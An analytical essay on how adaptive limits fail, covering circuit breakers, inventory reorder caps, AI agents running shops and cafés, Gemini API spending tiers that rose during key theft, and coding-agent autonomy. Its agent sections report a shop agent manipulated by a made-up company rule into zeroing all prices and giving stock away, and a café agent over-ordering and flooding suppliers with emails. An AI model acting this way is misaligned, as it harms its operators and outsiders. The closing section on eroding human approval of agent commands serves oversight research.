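The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), adds a test on market data. According to Vereckey's MIT Sloan article, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the test used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely. The model predicts this, but large falls tend to be volatile even when no halt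 is near, so the pattern alone does not prove a magnet effect.

### The four halts of March 2020

The US stock market's circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Each time, the S&P 500 crossed only the first trigger, a fall of 7 per cent from the previous close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
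| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

In 2016 an SEC advisory committee proposed loosening the US triggers, partly because of China's experience. After the four trading halts of March 2020, the US exchanges studied the episode at the SEC's request. The resulting *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent, in which prices move faster towards a trigger as they approach it. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent and then rose without reaching the 7 per cent trigger. On the four halt days it kept falling after trading resumed but never reached 13 per cent. The group inferred that prices had settled at levels unconnected with either trigger.

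The evidence at 7 per cent is thin, though. A magnet effect should appear in the minutes before a halt, but on 16 March the market traded for only one second before halting. The other two early halts came after less than six minutes of trading, and on all three mornings E-mini prices had already fallen to their overnight limit of 5 per cent. That leaves 18 March, when the market fell for about two hours before the halt, and the near miss on 11 March. Further losses after a halt also do not rule out a magnet effect before it. The evidence at 13 per cent is somewhat better, because on 16 March the index came within one percentage point of that trigger without reaching it.

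Other researchers disagree about what happened in the minutes before the halts. *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, published by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy soon afterwards, noted that prices fell faster as they neared the trigger and took this as a sign of a magnet effect, though it described earlier research as mixed. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, used detailed trading data and reported instead that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The federation represents exchanges, and the working group consisted of exchanges and other market bodies, with advisers from trading firms and banks, so both had an interest in defending the existing system. But they also had more detailed evidence than the early commentary.

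Sources agree more that the market kept working. The working group found that volatility subsided after trading resumed, and it credited the halts. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the trigger and would probably have been fine without halts. Nobody can observe the same mornings without a circuit breaker, so either view could be right.

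### Why China and the United States may have differed

The most likely explanation is how large the triggers were compared with ordinary price movements. The S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent within a day only 16 times since 1962, including the four halts. China's breaker would have triggered more often than that in one summer. Chen therefore recommends wider limits where prices normally move more, as in China.

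The consequences of a halt also differed. An American investor who failed to sell before the 7 per cent trigger had to wait 15 minutes, and the market closed for the day only if losses reached 20 per cent. In China, a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. In the model, a halt lasts until the end of the day, so the model describes China's second trigger better than the first American one.

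The kind of investors in the market may have mattered too. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* notes that individuals dominate China's market, and finds that unequal information and a shortage of willing traders on one side of the market influenced the magnet effect near the triggers. The newness of the rule may also have played a part. In the US, some task force members had doubts after the 9 March halt about stopping trading so early in the day, but became more comfortable with it as the other halts followed.

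Basing the halt on volatility instead of price might weaken the effect. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), a volatility-based halt attracts prices less strongly. Traders can still change volatility by selling, so some feedback may remain.

The SEC made the US rule permanent in 2022 and required the exchanges to analyse any future halt. The working group had no data on a magnet effect near the 20 per cent trigger, the only one in the US that closes the market for the day, so it drew no conclusion about it.

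## Automated stock ordering when demand shifts

A trading halt usually ends within hours, but when a limit cuts a shop's order, the shelf may stay empty for weeks until the next order arrives. Goods also keep arriving for weeks after customers stop wanting them. Because of these delays, it matters how much past data a reordering program uses and how tightly a cap holds it to its usual orders.

### How a reordering program works

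A simple reordering program repeats these steps every week:

1. Forecast weekly demand as the average of sales over the last p weeks.
2. Multiply the forecast by L, the number of weeks the order must cover, and add some safety stock. The result is the target.
3. Count the goods on the shelf and on order, subtract any that the shop owes to customers, and order enough to reach the target.
4. If the order is above a cap, such as twice the normal weekly order, reduce it to the cap.

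Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare define L as the delivery time plus one. If delivery takes three weeks, this week's order has to last until next week's order arrives in four weeks, so L is 4.

The cap guards against errors in the earlier steps. If a cashier enters 1,000 packs instead of 10, the forecast jumps and the program tries to order far more stock than customers want.

### A surge of eight weeks

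Suppose a shop sells 100 packs of paper towels a week. Its program uses a four-week window, with L set to 4 and a safety stock of 100 packs, so the target is 500. Every Sunday evening there are 100 packs on the shelf and 300 on order, so the program orders another 100. The cap is fixed at 200, twice the normal order.

Demand then doubles to 200 a week for eight weeks before returning to 100. We assume for now that customers who find the shelf empty wait for their packs. After the first week of the surge, the average of the last four weeks is 125 and the target is 600. The shelf is empty and 300 packs are on order, so the program calculates an order for 300 more. Of these, 200 replace the week's sales and 100 raise the stock to match the new forecast. The cap cuts the order to 200.

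In the table, a negative number on the shelf means packs that the shop owes to customers.

| Week | Demand | Order without cap | On the shelf | Order with cap | On the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | −100 | 200 | −100 |
| 4 | 200 | 300 | −300 | 200 | −300 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | −100 | 200 | −300 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 200 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 200 | −100 |
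| 12 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 14 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When demand doubles, a cap of twice the normal order is too low. The shop can replace what it sells each week, but it can't make up the shortfall from the weeks before the larger orders began to arrive, so it owes its customers 300 packs for as long as the surge lasts. Without the cap, it clears the whole backlog by the end of week 7. The shop can clear the backlog during the surge only if the cap is higher than the new demand. A cap of 250 would reduce the backlog by 50 packs a week.

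A rolling baseline would raise the cap only slowly. If the shop set the cap at twice the average of its last 26 orders, the cap would reach 268 by week 8, when the surge is nearly over.

The cap reduces the surplus when demand falls. Without it, the shop has 500 packs left in week 12, five times the usual amount. With it, the surplus peaks at 300. A cap therefore limits the waste after a short surge but prolongs the shortage in a long one, and in week 1 the shop cannot tell from its sales record which kind it is facing.

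Real customers often go elsewhere instead of waiting, so the program's data include only what the shop sold. In the earlier example, the program without a cap orders 300 packs in week 1, but the shop has only 100 packs to sell in each of the next three weeks. The shop records weekly sales of 100, as if demand had returned to normal, and the program cuts its weekly order to 100 during the worst of the shortage. A designer can avoid this by leaving weeks with empty shelves out of the average, or by estimating how much customers would have bought.

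### The bullwhip effect

In the example without a cap, customers bought between 100 and 200 packs a week, but the supplier received weekly orders ranging from 0 to 300. This amplification is called the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, calculated how large it must be for one retailer and one manufacturer.

The calculation is short. Let D(t) be demand in week t. The program replaces what it sold and adjusts its stock by L times the change in the forecast. From one week to the next, a moving average over p weeks gains the newest value and loses the one from p weeks earlier, so:

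change in forecast = (D(t) − D(t−p)) / p

order = (1 + L/p) × D(t) − (L/p) × D(t−p)

If demand in one week is independent of demand in the others, the variances add:

variance of orders / variance of demand = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

This is a minimum, because a program that also recomputes its safety stock from recent forecast errors adds further variation. (The formula allows an order to be negative, as if the shop could return goods.)

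The next table uses L = 4. Its last two columns are for the paper towels again. They show the case where demand doubles permanently, there is no cap, and customers wait.

| Weeks in the window (p) | Variance of orders / variance of demand | Largest order | Week in which the backlog clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 300 | 7 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 250 | 10 |
| 13 | 1.8 | 231 | 14 |
| 26 | 1.36 | 215 | 24 |

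A short window adapts quickly but turns ordinary ups and downs into large swings in orders. With a 26-week window, the supplier sees almost the same pattern as the shop, but customers may wait nearly half a year for supply to catch up. No value of p avoids both problems. The amplification depends only on the ratio of L to p, so the shop can also reduce it by getting its goods sooner. If delivery takes one week instead of three, L falls to 2, and a four-week window amplifies the variance 2.5 times instead of five.

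Chen, Drezner and colleagues also extended their results to longer supply chains. If a wholesaler with the same window and delivery time applies the same rule to the shop's orders, then by the same algebra the variance of its own orders is 33 times that of customer demand. If the wholesaler could forecast from the shop's sales instead, the figure would be 13.

The bullwhip effect also loosens limits that a supplier computes from its customers' past orders, as distributors of some medicines do. Suppose weekly demand at the shop has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 130 if the supplier computed it from the shop's sales. With a four-week window, the ordering program raises the standard deviation of the shop's orders to about 22, so a limit computed from orders would be 167, although customer demand is the same.

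### Instacart in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, shoppers' behaviour changed so quickly that many retailers' data no longer reflected it. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, sends workers into shops to collect what its customers have ordered online. It does not stock the shelves, but it has to predict what will be on them, using data from a window of past shopping trips.

From mid-March, the measure Instacart used to judge these predictions fell from 93 per cent to 61 per cent, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). People who had bought toilet paper occasionally were suddenly clearing the shelves of it. Instacart's own account, *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, reports that the number of ordered items its workers found fell by nearly 30 per cent at the beginning of March, and that order volumes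 were up 500 per cent on the year before.

Instacart cut the window of past data its model used from 30 days to one week, and in some cases to three days, though Vanian gives the new maximum as ten days. A week after a sudden change, a seven-day window contains only new data, while more than three-quarters of the data in a 30-day window still comes from before the change. Instacart's machine learning director, Sharath Rao, described the choice to Vanian as a trade-off between the amount of data and how recent it is.

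By June the measure was back to about 85 per cent. The shorter window probably helped, but the whole recovery cannot be attributed to it, because Instacart also ran the model more often, adjusted its settings and more than doubled the number of products it covered. Shops may also have been easier to predict once the first wave of stockpiling was over. Instacart later wrote that the model it used at the time had trouble keeping up with stock levels that changed so quickly.

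Retailers also limited how much each customer could buy. Instacart built a tool that let them send it these limits, and was soon tracking them for more than 350 retailers. Such limits can be fixed amounts, with the shop deciding how many packs of toilet paper each household may buy. A limit of twice a household's usual purchase would have worked badly, because a family that had never bought flour could not have bought any, and one that always bought in bulk could have kept doing so.

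### Amazon's limits on sellers' stock

Unlike the shop with empty shelves, Amazon had too little room for stock as online shopping boomed in 2020. Many independent sellers keep their goods in Amazon's warehouses, and Amazon packs and delivers them. In July of that year, Amazon began to limit how many units of each product a seller could store.

The limits depended on how fast a product had recently sold. This caused problems for new, seasonal and fast-growing products, according to Thrasio's *Amazon’s New Inventory Restrictions May Impact Your Amazon FBA Business*. Recent sales are the least reliable guide to future sales for these products. New products had no sales, and EcomCrew's *Amazon Sellers Are Experiencing Massive Reductions in Restock Limits* reports that Amazon allowed 200 units of each. That would last more than six months for a product that sells one unit a day, but ten days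 for one that sells 20.

In April 2021 Amazon replaced these limits with a single allowance for each seller and type of storage. A seller could now give a new product more room by storing less of something else. The following month Amazon reduced the allowances. According to ChannelX, Amazon said that sellers could still hold two to three months' stock on average and that it had taken similar steps with its own retail products.

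Amazon's explanation for sellers, *Restock limits by storage type*, says that machine learning models forecast seasonal sales from previous sales volume, and that the new limits also take account of peak periods and newly added products. The limits were therefore not a simple multiple of past sales. This kind of forecast can anticipate Christmas demand, but only if the seller's sales history includes an earlier Christmas.

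Delivery times made the seasonal problem worse. On Amazon's British seller forum, a contributor to the discussion *Restock limit* wrote that nothing sent from 3 December in the previous year had reached the warehouses until January. Sellers therefore wanted to build up stock in October and November, before the sales that would justify it. Suppose a toy sells 100 units a month for most of the year and 1,500 in December. At the end of October, a limit equal to three months' recent sales would be 300 units, a fifth of what the seller needs. If the toy then sells out, the record shows 300 sales instead of 1,500, and next year's forecast is too low as well.

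Some of these limits made sense from Amazon's side, because its storage space was scarce and past sales are a reasonable guide to how soon a product will sell. Amazon also softens sudden cuts by not cancelling shipments that were within the limit when the seller created them, even if the limit later falls. This protects goods already on the way, but not those still in a factory.

In 2025, changes in American tariffs gave sellers a new reason to buy ahead of demand. SPS Commerce's *Amazon Seller Updates* relays reports that from April Amazon blocked shipments of more than about 90 days' stock of a product, without formally announcing a limit. The reports are second-hand and do not show that the tariffs caused the limits. But such a limit would hinder a seller who wanted to import six months' stock before a tariff rose. Past sales indicate how fast the goods will sell, but not that they will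 soon cost more to import, which is the seller's reason for ordering early.

### AI agents that run shops

An ordinary reordering program applies a formula to a list of products. An AI agent in charge of a shop also decides what to sell, finds suppliers and sets prices, so it can lose money in many more ways. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has run several such shops since 2025.

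Andon Labs and Anthropic put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions, which said that there was room for about 30 of each product, that the agent should not make orders "excessively larger than this", and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The figure of 30 came from the storage space, not from past orders. It was not a hard limit, because the model itself had to apply it.

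The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others did the same. The agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. A limit of twice the usual order value might well have caught this purchase, since tungsten costs far more than snacks and drinks. But customers wanted the cubes, and the purchase would have been a good one if the agent had charged a sensible price. The mistake was the selling price, which a limit on purchases does not cover. Such a limit also would not have prevented the discounts and free items that customers talked the agent into giving them.

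For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and showed the agent what it had paid for each item. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) explains that the agent could not make payments itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. A second agent acted as chief executive and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it was introduced, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Anthropic had more success with a fixed procedure that made the shop's agent research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

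In this phase, the agents were ready to lock in a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A spending limit would not have flagged the mistake, because the purchase was worth $260, less than the shop could take in sales in a day.

Later in 2025, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried the shop for three weeks. The agent started with $1,000. A person approved its orders at first, and then it could place orders of up to $80 on its own, according to Futurism's *King Claudius*. To Vima, which republished the newspaper's account, describes how nearly 70 journalists tried to persuade the agent to give things away. One of them cited an invented company rule, and the agent cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine,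 and gave them all away. It finished more than $1,000 in debt.

A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so if the limit worked as described, a person must have let the order through. Limits on spending would not have stopped the agent from giving away stock that the shop already owned. A limit based on past prices would have stopped this, for example by blocking any price less than half the usual one. A rule against selling below cost would also have stopped it, and would work from the first day because it needs no price history.

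### A café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm where an agent based on Google's Gemini ran almost everything except making the coffee. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that a few weeks later less than $5,000 was left of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. The agent had ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. It bought far too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' deadlines on others, which left the café with no sandwiches.

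Past orders would have been little help in setting limits on the early ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that the agent bought 120 eggs in the first week for a café without a stove. There was no record to compare this with, and 120 eggs is a normal order for many cafés. Napkins and gloves are cheap, so a spending limit would have had to be very low to stop orders for them. A maximum quantity based on storage space, like the 30 items in Project Vend, could have stopped the early orders on the first day if the ordering system had enforced it.

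A longer record would have made it possible to cap bread orders, but the cap would have helped only on days when the agent ordered too much, because a limit cannot place an order that the agent has missed.

Andon Labs attributed the ordering problems to the agent's limited context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The agent lost track of earlier orders when they dropped out of the window. A reordering program avoids this because its third step counts what is already on order. Without that count, the paper towel program would order 400 packs in a normal week instead of 100. An AI agent could look up the amount on order in an ordinary database each time it orders, which would address the cause instead of blocking some of the results.

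PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent placed ten orders with the same supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. A limit on order frequency would have helped, as it would have with the accounting agent's loop. The agent's mistakes also burdened suppliers, because it often sent them several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. Willison objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, and argues that a person should check any action that affects outsiders.

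Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, using a Claude-based agent that has a company credit card and started with $100,000. Within weeks the agent had ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Accounts differ on how closely people supervise it. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under the agent's name, says that most decisions, including stock orders, go ahead without human input. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that an SFGate reporter who visited in September found that people still had to approve whatever the agent decided.

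By then the balance had fallen to $60,000, a drop of about $8,000 a month over five months, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. If the balance fell steadily, no month looked unusual compared with the one before, and a limit of twice the shop's normal spending would never have taken effect. A minimum balance would eventually have stopped the losses. An alert comparing costs with revenue could have shown the problem in the first month, although a new shop may reasonably lose money for a while.

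## How limits rise without anyone deciding to raise them

Some limits let an agent spend up to twice its usual amount, with the usual amount calculated from a rolling baseline of recent spending. What the agent spends today then helps determine what it may spend next week, so an agent that spends more because its limit allows it will raise that limit. Its spending can grow a hundredfold this way without ever exceeding the limit, even when everyone involved means well.

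### An agent that fills its limit

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $100 on each of the last 30 days, and its daily limit is twice the 95th percentile of its daily spending, or $200. The workshop's staff notice that the agent usually has money left in the afternoon and start sending it requests they would once have put off. From then on it spends its full limit every day on things somebody wanted, even if the workshop could have done without them.

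The baseline is the second-highest total in the window, so two $200 days raise the limit to $400. Two days at $400 raise it to $800, and it keeps doubling every two days. On day 13 the agent spends $12,800, which brings its total to $38,000. At its old rate it would have spent $1,300. A real workshop would run out of things to buy long before that, but an AI agent that pays for its own computing might not.

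A limit of twice the 30-day mean rises more slowly. Each night it goes up by one-fifteenth of the difference between that day's spending and the daily total that drops out of the window. The limit is $793 on day 31 and passes $10,000 on day 82.

For an exponentially weighted moving average z, the growth follows a simple formula. If λ is the weight on the newest day and m is the multiplier, an agent that fills its limit spends m × z, so:

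new z = λ × m × z + (1 − λ) × z = (1 + λ × (m − 1)) × z

With λ = 0.25 and m = 2, the limit grows by 25 per cent a day. Reducing the weight λ to 0.065, which corresponds to a 30-day window, slows the growth to 6.5 per cent a day.

| Limit | Growth in daily spending after the first day | Passes $1,000 | Passes $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the 95th percentile of 30 days | Doubles every two days | Day 7 | Day 13 |
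| Twice the moving average, λ = 0.25 | 25% a day | Day 9 | Day 19 |
| Twice the moving average, λ = 0.065 | 6.5% a day | Day 27 | Day 64 |
| Twice the 30-day mean | 3 to 6% a day | Day 36 | Day 82 |

The rules that adapt fastest to a real rise in need also drift fastest, because the spending record looks the same in both cases.

Under the 30-day mean, spending rises by at most 6 per cent a day after the first jump, so someone comparing each day with the day before would see little that looked odd. The percentile cap's doublings are easier for a person to spot, but an alert with the same baseline and multiplier would never go off, because no day's spending exceeds twice the 95th percentile. Comparing the current week's spending with that of the agent's first month would reveal the drift under any of the four rules.

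Spending can grow even if the agent never uses its whole limit. If the agent uses a share u of the limit each day and the multiplier is m, spending grows whenever u × m is more than 1. With a multiplier of 2, it grows at any share above half. An agent that uses 60 per cent of its percentile cap raises its spending by 20 per cent every two days and passes $10,000 on day 51.

A percentile cap can rise even when spending is normal on nearly every day. Suppose the agent spends $100 on 28 days out of every 30 and reaches its limit on the last two, when the workshop restocks. Those two days double the limit, which reaches $12,800 after six months. With the same spending, a limit of twice the mean would level off at about $215. Cloudflare's rolling baseline for AI users also doubles a 95th percentile, but it only triggers alerts.

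Lowering the multiplier to 1 would stop the upward drift. But recorded spending could then never exceed the limit, so the limit could only stay the same or fall as busier days left the window.

### Google's usage tiers

A provider can also raise limits in steps as a customer's record grows. Google does this for the Gemini API, which other companies' programs use to access its Gemini models. In March 2026, Google announced that it would move customers to higher usage tiers automatically (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Each tier now had a monthly spending cap, which was higher for higher tiers. Google also lowered the amount a customer had to spend to move up.

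Google's *Billing*, a guide for developers, gives the thresholds:

| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Links an active billing account | $250 |
| 2 | Has paid $100, with 3 days since the first successful payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | Has paid $1,000, with 30 days since the first successful payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

An account that has just qualified for Tier 2 may therefore spend 20 times as much in a month as it has paid in total. For Tier 3, it may spend 20 to 100 times as much. The cap on a new account that spends steadily can rise from $250 to at least $20,000 in 30 days.

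In effect, the window covers the account's entire history. Total payments never fall, so an account that spent heavily for one month several years ago still qualifies. The total also includes payments for every Google Cloud product. A company that pays $50 a month to show maps on its website reaches $1,000 after 20 months, which qualifies it to spend $20,000 a month, 400 times its usual bill, on AI models it may never have used.

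The tiers still added some protection, because accounts previously had no such cap. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes the February theft from three developers in Mexico whose account normally paid $180 a month. At that rate, an account's total spending reaches $1,000 in about six months. If theirs was older than that, a Tier 3 cap of $20,000 would have cut the loss by three-quarters, while a cap of $100,000 would not have reduced it.

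### Attacks that raised their own limits

In the $18,000 case that Tom's Hardware covered, the attacker found a web service that Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, had published months earlier. Davies' Tier 2 account had a cap of $2,000 (about US$1,400 if that is in Australian dollars, as the article's headline implies). According to Tom's Hardware, when spending passed $1,000 during the attack, Google moved the account to Tier 3 without notice, which raised the cap to between $20,000 and $100,000.

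The attacker's spending had therefore raised the limit that should have stopped it. The 30-day condition did not prevent this because the account was already old enough. Davies received a budget alert the next morning, after Google had charged A$10,000 to his card. Another A$15,000 in charges went through while he was talking to Google's support staff.

Other customers had similar losses. In *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, published in May by the technology news site The Register, Johnson (2026) reported that one user's caps should have stopped any bill above $250. Google says such caps can rise automatically to $100,000 once an account is over a month old and has spent $1,000 in total.

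Rod Danan, who runs a company that helps people prepare for job interviews, had never paid more than $50 a month for Google Maps. In March he received an alert for $3,000, and five minutes later Google charged him another $5,000. By the time he shut the service down, the total was $10,138, although he said he had spending caps in place. Nearly all of it was for generating videos and images, which his product does not do.

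Danan had put his Maps key in his website's public code, as Google advised. A security researcher told Johnson that Google had begun letting the same keys give access to Gemini about three years earlier. The accounts' long records of small bills came from a time when someone with a stolen key could do much less damage.

A cap that a customer sets for a single project might not have saved Danan either. Stephen and Babar warn that such caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that customers must pay for anything spent in the meantime. At $5,000 every five minutes, that would be about $10,000.

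### Tenfold in 31 minutes

The most detailed record comes from a Brazilian who runs the website of his family's tyre shop. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, he wrote that the shop's monthly bill had always been around $44. On 10 June, attackers used an old Maps key to send nearly 600,000 requests in two hours. He logged Google's charges to the shop's card:

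| Local time | Charge |
|---|---|
| 12:22 | R$2,000 |
| 12:26 | R$5,000 |
| 12:37 | R$10,000 |
| 12:53 | R$20,000 |

These amounts are billing thresholds, not spending caps. Google's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle* explains that, under threshold billing, Google charges the customer whenever unpaid costs reach the threshold. Here the threshold rose tenfold in 31 minutes, with each successful charge followed by a larger one. A rising threshold gives a growing business fewer and larger card payments, but during a theft it lets more debt build up before the next payment can fail.

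The next charge failed because the card had reached its credit limit, an absolute ceiling set by the bank and the only limit that held. It stopped the payments but did not cap the bill. The shop had paid about $7,500, and another $6,500 was pending.

The tier caps probably made no difference here. The shop had used Google Cloud since 2020, and at $44 a month it would have paid more than $2,800 by June 2026. If Google counted those payments, the account already qualified for Tier 3 before the attack, and $14,000 is below the lowest Tier 3 cap.

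Late billing data and warnings made the losses worse. The shop's billing data took ten hours to appear, and the automatic warning of suspicious activity arrived two hours after the attack. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026) describes delays of up to 36 hours before detailed usage data became visible. According to Google's guide, tier upgrades usually take effect within ten minutes, so a cap can rise long before anyone can see the usage that raised it.

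### Refunds, but the same policy

Google at first told Danan that it had found no evidence of fraud and refused to refund him. After The Register published its story, Google reimbursed him and Isuru Fonseka, another customer named in it. Google appears to have waived Davies' charges too, and his bank returned the payments that had gone through. Another customer wrote in the tyre shop's thread that Google had cancelled 75 per cent of a bill for about $80,000. The remaining $20,000 was 100 times that company's monthly spending. The shop's owner described three conversations with support staff in five days but no refund.

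According to an update to Johnson's article, Google said it would keep raising spending limits automatically. But from 19 June, the Gemini API was to reject keys that customers had not restricted to particular services. This closes one route into an account without changing how its spending limit rises.

Under Google's Prepay plan, customers buy credits in advance, and every key on the account stops working when the balance reaches zero. Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* says that customers with a consistent payment history can switch plans once they reach the higher tiers, so this restriction, too, loosens with past behaviour. But Google has since begun moving existing accounts from paying afterwards to paying in advance. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, dates the migration instructions to 10 August.

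A prepaid balance strictly limits spending as long as it isn't refilled automatically. Google recommends automatic refills to avoid interruptions, but a thief could then keep spending until the account reached its tier cap. Customers can prevent this by setting a monthly maximum for refills. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that Google has also introduced hard spend caps for some of its cloud services.

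### Paying customers cut off at $250

Limits that fail to rise also do harm. In *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working*, another thread on Google's forum, a customer wrote that their company had spent nearly $2,000 over more than a month and should have been in Tier 3, but the automatic upgrade had not happened. When the company reached the Tier 1 cap of $250, its product, which had real users, could make no more requests until the next month. Buying more credit would not have helped, because the tier cap applies whatever the balance.

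A second company in the thread had the same problem and spent less than $600 a month. A customer in *Gemini API billing account is stuck on Paid Tier 1* had used about $246 of the service, more than the $100 needed for Tier 2, but had paid with Google's start-up credits. The customer asked whether Google counted only card payments.

These are false stops, and they would be much more common if a person had to approve every increase. A small company whose product suddenly becomes popular may need ten times its usual capacity within a day. Stephen and Babar present the automatic upgrades as a way for customers to get more capacity sooner, and say that Google also uses the tiers to manage total load on its systems and share access fairly. For Google, payment history is a sensible guide to whether a customer will pay.

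Past payment is a poor guide to whether the customer wants to spend the money. Google's rule is based on how much an account has paid and how old it is, but not on how quickly the payments came. A company that pays $1,000 over two years qualifies, and so does one that is charged $1,000 in an hour because someone used its stolen key. If the rule had excluded payments from the last few days, Davies' account would have kept its old cap overnight. Companies that were really growing would have had to wait a few days longer for a higher cap.

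Anthropic's API tiers also depend on an organisation's history. Google and Anthropic both keep limits fixed between upgrades, so the limits cannot creep up every night like the purchasing agent's. The danger is in the upgrade, which at Google can multiply the cap by ten or more.

### More trust in coding agents

A limit based on how much freedom users usually give an agent can also rise as their habits change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on these habits from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default at the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent.

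The agent's longest stretches of work also got longer. Anthropic measured the time from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

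Suppose a company stops its coding agents once they have worked for twice the 99.9th percentile of past working times. If its agents followed the same pattern, the limit would have risen from less than 50 minutes to more than 90 in a little over three months, without anyone choosing the new figure. A limit of twice the 95th percentile would hardly have changed. A designer who picks a very high percentile to avoid false stops is therefore basing the limit on the part of the record that changes fastest.

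The longest working times fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. A baseline that pools many users can therefore change even if no individual's habits do.

The growth in automatic approval would weaken a different kind of limit, one set as a multiple of the average. Suppose a company flags any team whose share of sessions with everything approved automatically is more than twice the average. When the average is 20 per cent, it flags teams above 40 per cent. When the average reaches 40 per cent, it flags only those above 80 per cent. At 50 per cent, the threshold is 100 per cent, and no team can exceed it.

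Some of this extra trust may be justified. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks this is because experienced users had switched from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If an agent makes fewer serious mistakes, a limit based on how people treated it a year ago will cause many false stops.

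But the experienced users in this comparison were also heavy users, who may have been more willing than new users to trust the agent from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February must have averaged about five a day. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, so trust may be harder to justify in other fields.

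### When approval becomes a habit

Later evidence suggests that approvals are a much less reliable record of trust than they seemed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests. Most of these requests were probably harmless. To find out how closely people check requests, Anthropic had a research firm show a clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers in the middle of a coding session.

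Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused the command. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, which may have made them less careful. Even so, the decline within a session suggests that people pay less attention as the requests add up. A system that learned its limits from past approvals would treat each approval as evidence that the command was safe.

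By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let Claude run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broader than they looked. A rule that lets Claude run any Python program, for example, effectively lets it do almost anything, because a Python program can itself run other commands. Someone who adds such a rule to avoid one tiresome question may not realise that it lifts nearly every restriction.

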